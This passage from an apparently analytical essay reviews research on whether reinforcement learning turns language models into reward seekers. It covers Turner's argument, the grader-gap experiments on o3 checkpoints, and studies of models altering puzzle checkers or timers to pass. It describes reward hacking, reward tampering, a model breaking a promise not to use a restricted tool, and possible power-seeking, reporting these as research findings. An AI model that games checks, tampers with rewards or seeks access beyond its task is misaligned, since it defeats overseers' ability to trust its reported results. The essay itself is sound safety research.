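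This concession means that reward-seeking could be a case of sharpening. Suppose one in 1,000 rollouts includes a thought about what the grader will reward. A run of 5.3 million rollouts would then include 5,300 with such a thought. If these succeed 60% of the time and the others 50%, their average advantage is about +0.10, so training makes such thoughts more common. Thinking about the grader probably doesn't help on a mathematics problem with a fixed answer, but it may help on a programming task with vague instructions and specific tests.

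The follow-up also distinguishes reward optimization, in which a system tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, from specification gaming, in which it finds unintended ways to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program. Turner argues that nearly all the reward hacking observed so far is specification gaming. As evidence, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model toward changing its own reward function. The model changed it in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials.

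That is good evidence that the model had no strong tendency to tamper, but it is less reassuring about what further training would do. Even at a rate of one in 4,000, tampering would appear about 1,300 times in 5.3 million rollouts. If it earned reward where honest attempts failed, training could reinforce it.

Turner still predicts that standard reinforcement learning will not produce a true reward optimizer by itself. To prove this wrong, a trained system that could either get reward without completing the task or complete the task without reward would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal.

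#### Replies to Turner

Commenters replied that the line between gaming a specification and optimizing reward is blurry. In one case, a model tasked with speeding up a function changed the timer to report zero. One could view the timer either as part of the reward or as an input to it, like a camera.

Another commenter argued that models such as OpenAI's o3 already pursue something close to reward. They try to complete "the task", sometimes in new ways that training never rewarded, and what they treat as the task is often closer to what the grader accepts than to what people want. The commenter did not expect such a model to seize its reward signal if it could, but thought the trend could make reinforcement learning unsafe for similar reasons. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* supports part of this, reporting that earlier systems usually found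 hacks by accident, while recent models often reason about how their work will be evaluated and act on it.

Cohen replies that the ultimate motive doesn't matter, because an agent that uses reward to refine its idea of success and then pursues success is optimizing reward. This is a fair answer for predicting behavior while the grader is present. But motives matter when the grader is absent, because an agent that wants valid proofs may then act differently from one that wants a reward of 1.

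Other critics pointed out that the choice of algorithm matters. Turner's essay is mainly about policy gradient methods such as GRPO, but a system that plans by searching for actions with high predicted reward does optimize reward directly. AlphaZero's search for winning moves is close to this.

#### Can strong training move a model past human patterns?

The 2026 essay *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* suggests that the answer may depend on how strong the training is. It describes a pretrained model as a collection of predictors for different kinds of people. Weak reinforcement learning may mostly select among these personas, for example by making a careful and helpful one more common. The essay argues that strong reinforcement learning pushes the model toward whatever behavior earns reward, even if it matches no human pattern.

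The essay's main evidence is that a model's written reasoning can become less readable and less faithful under strong training. This shows that training can move a model away from human text, but not that it moves the model toward an optimum. The multilingual gibberish in the sail-problem experiment wasn't needed to earn the reward, so it was probably drift. If strong training does move a model away from human patterns, samples from the base model become less useful for predicting what the trained model will do, but that alone doesn't make arguments from the limit of optimization more reliable.

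### Does reward-seeking grow during training?

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation organization Apollo Research, tested whether a model follows what it believes its grader wants. They call a model reward-seeking if changing this belief changes its behavior. Their definition covers both a model that values approval for its own sake and one that uses approval to protect another goal.

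They trained two copies of the same model on made-up documents. One copy learned that graders prefer one coding style and the developer prefers another, and the other copy learned the reverse. The grader gap is how much more often the first copy uses its graders' preferred style than the second copy does. If the first copy uses that style 70% of the time and the second uses it 30%, the gap is 40 points. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, and one that follows the developer's preference has a negative gap.

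The researchers applied this test to several checkpoints of an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap trended upward over the run, while gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. In a test of honesty, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. What the model believed the grader rewarded strongly affected whether the late checkpoint kept the promise, but had much less effect on the early checkpoint.

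To check the method, they also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, so the method detected a difference that the researchers had reason to expect.

More reinforcement learning made the model more responsive to the grader, which is the best evidence here for the direction that limit arguments predict. But this evidence comes from one training run, and the test doesn't show that the model would seize control of its reward. The comparison also starts from an early reinforcement learning checkpoint rather than the purely pretrained model, so it can't show whether training discovered the tendency or sharpened it.

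Sharpening is plausible because thoughts about graders are not rare. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, Anthropic has deliberately created a reward-seeking version of Claude. That shows a developer can train a model to seek reward, as Turner expected, but not that ordinary training would make a model seek reward.

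### Where does reward hacking come from?

Reward hacking is easier to study than motives because researchers can check whether a response did the task. Khalifa and colleagues gave a model a puzzle and a program that checked the answer, and the model could alter either the puzzle or the program. They used a separate, hidden check to determine whether the model had solved the original puzzle.

Only two of eight existing models learned to hack when trained with GRPO. The other six got better at the actual puzzle. All eight had the same reward, and any of them could have earned it in full by hacking, so an argument from the reward alone can't explain why they differed.

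The researchers then fine-tuned the six resistant models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2% (fewer than 200) were hacks. After fine-tuning, the models still hacked at a rate near zero. During reinforcement learning, the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90%, and both exceeded 96% in the final evaluation. Smaller models hacked less than 20% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B almost never did.

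The demonstrations also influenced how the models hacked. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model almost always changed the check, while a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone changed the problem. A few examples in earlier training can therefore determine whether a behavior grows and what form it takes.

If training had only filtered the fine-tuned models' outputs, hacks would have dominated only on puzzles where they were already more common than honest solutions. Khalifa and colleagues found that some models also gave up correct solutions in favor of hacks. This resembles the two-method example, in which a policy gradient makes one method crowd out another that earns the same reward.

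Reward hacking doesn't always increase during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) compared training on programming tests that accepted some wrong solutions with training on stricter tests. Wrong solutions that passed the leaky tests did not become more common during training. The flaws in these tests differed from task to task, so no single trick worked on all of them.

By contrast, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found substantially more hacking in DeepSeek-R1-Zero than in DeepSeek-V3 on the same multi-step tasks. The two models share a pretrained base, but DeepSeek-V3 went through post-training that R1-Zero skipped, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference. *SimHack* (2026) reports that the same starting model can develop very different amounts of hacking under different training recipes. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), reinforcement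 learning can both bring out new hacking behavior and amplify what a model learned in earlier fine-tuning.

#### Why the same kind of flaw can have opposite effects

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) offers a possible explanation for these conflicting results. The researchers trained a very small model on 64 multiplication problems with 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every probability exactly. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer.

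At the optimum under a KL penalty, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is the same as in the base model, about 13%. In actual training, however, the share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. When the same wrong answer was accepted for all 64 problems, the share averaged 16%, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, so that small increase could be chance. At a learning rate three times as high, the share rose by 60 points when all problems had the same accepted wrong answer, and still fell when each had its own.

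This happens because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Suppose the model earns a reward 60% of the time on each problem. A wrong answer then has an advantage of +0.4 where the verifier accepts it and −0.6 where the verifier rejects it. If the model gives this answer equally often on all problems, and updates carry over equally between them, training makes the answer more common only if the verifier accepts it on more than 60% of the problems. This threshold rises as the model improves. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the effect of sharing a wrong answer disappeared.

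A strong KL penalty returned the share of wrong answers to its starting level, as the theory of the optimum predicts. The theory is therefore correct for its own objective, but without a strong penalty the result depended on shared parameters and the learning rate. This explanation remains a hypothesis for large language models, because the researchers planted the errors in a model with only about 100,000 parameters. It would fit Zhang's result, where the flaws were specific to each task, and Khalifa and colleagues' result, where one trick worked on every puzzle.

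### What is a limit argument worth in each case?

The value of a limit argument depends on whether the base model already shows the predicted behavior at a practical rate, and on whether RLVR only sharpens strategies or also discovers them:

| | RLVR only sharpens | RLVR also discovers |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior present in the base model | Useful for predicting what may grow | Useful, but the behavior may take new forms |
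| Behavior absent from the base model | Worth little | Potentially important, if the rewards lead there |

#### Present in the base model, and RLVR sharpens

Here, sampling can show that the behavior exists, and a limit argument can show whether the reward favors it. Khalifa and colleagues' fine-tuned models hardly ever hacked at first, so their initial hacking rate gave little warning that hacking would grow. The reward accepted hacks, which did give a warning, although Llama-3.1-8B shows that the growth was not inevitable.

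A developer who finds such a behavior by sampling can check how often it earns reward when honest attempts fail, and whether it works on many tasks or only a few. These measurements are a better guide than the optimum alone to whether the behavior will become more common.

#### Absent from the base model, and RLVR sharpens

In this case, a limit argument is a poor forecast, even if its theorem is correct. The optimal policy may take over the reward channel in some sophisticated way, but training can't reinforce that strategy if the model never attempts it.

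It is hard to establish that a behavior is absent from a model, because a training run draws far more samples than an evaluation and can sample behavior that the evaluation missed. Reward-seeking is especially unlikely to be absent, because pretrained models have already learned what reward is and sometimes produce reasoning about it.

#### Present in the base model, and RLVR discovers

We can still use a limit argument to predict that a behavior the reward favors will become more common, but sampling from the base model no longer shows every form that behavior may take. For example, a base model might exploit only obvious flaws in a test, and training might then teach it to combine several harmless-looking steps into a hack it would almost never have produced before.

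Discovery can also make the prediction fail. If a model learns to solve a task honestly, hacking it earns little or no extra reward. Better abilities could therefore reduce hacking on ordinary tasks, while the model keeps learning hacks from tasks that are still too hard or have faulty tests.

#### Absent from the base model, and RLVR discovers

A limit argument could matter most here, because sampling the base model does not reveal what training will produce. For AlphaZero, reasoning from the optimum would have correctly predicted strong play that the untrained network never showed. But AlphaZero had search and self-play to help it reach that level, its only objective was winning, and it was later tested on the same game it had trained on.

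Power-seeking in a language model would need a similar path. The model would have to receive higher rewards for gaining access or resources, first on tasks where a small gain helps and later on tasks that require more. Ordinary mathematics problems don't reward this, but long tasks with tools might. Developers can use the optimum to identify which behavior to look for, then check whether their training tasks reward the smaller steps toward it.
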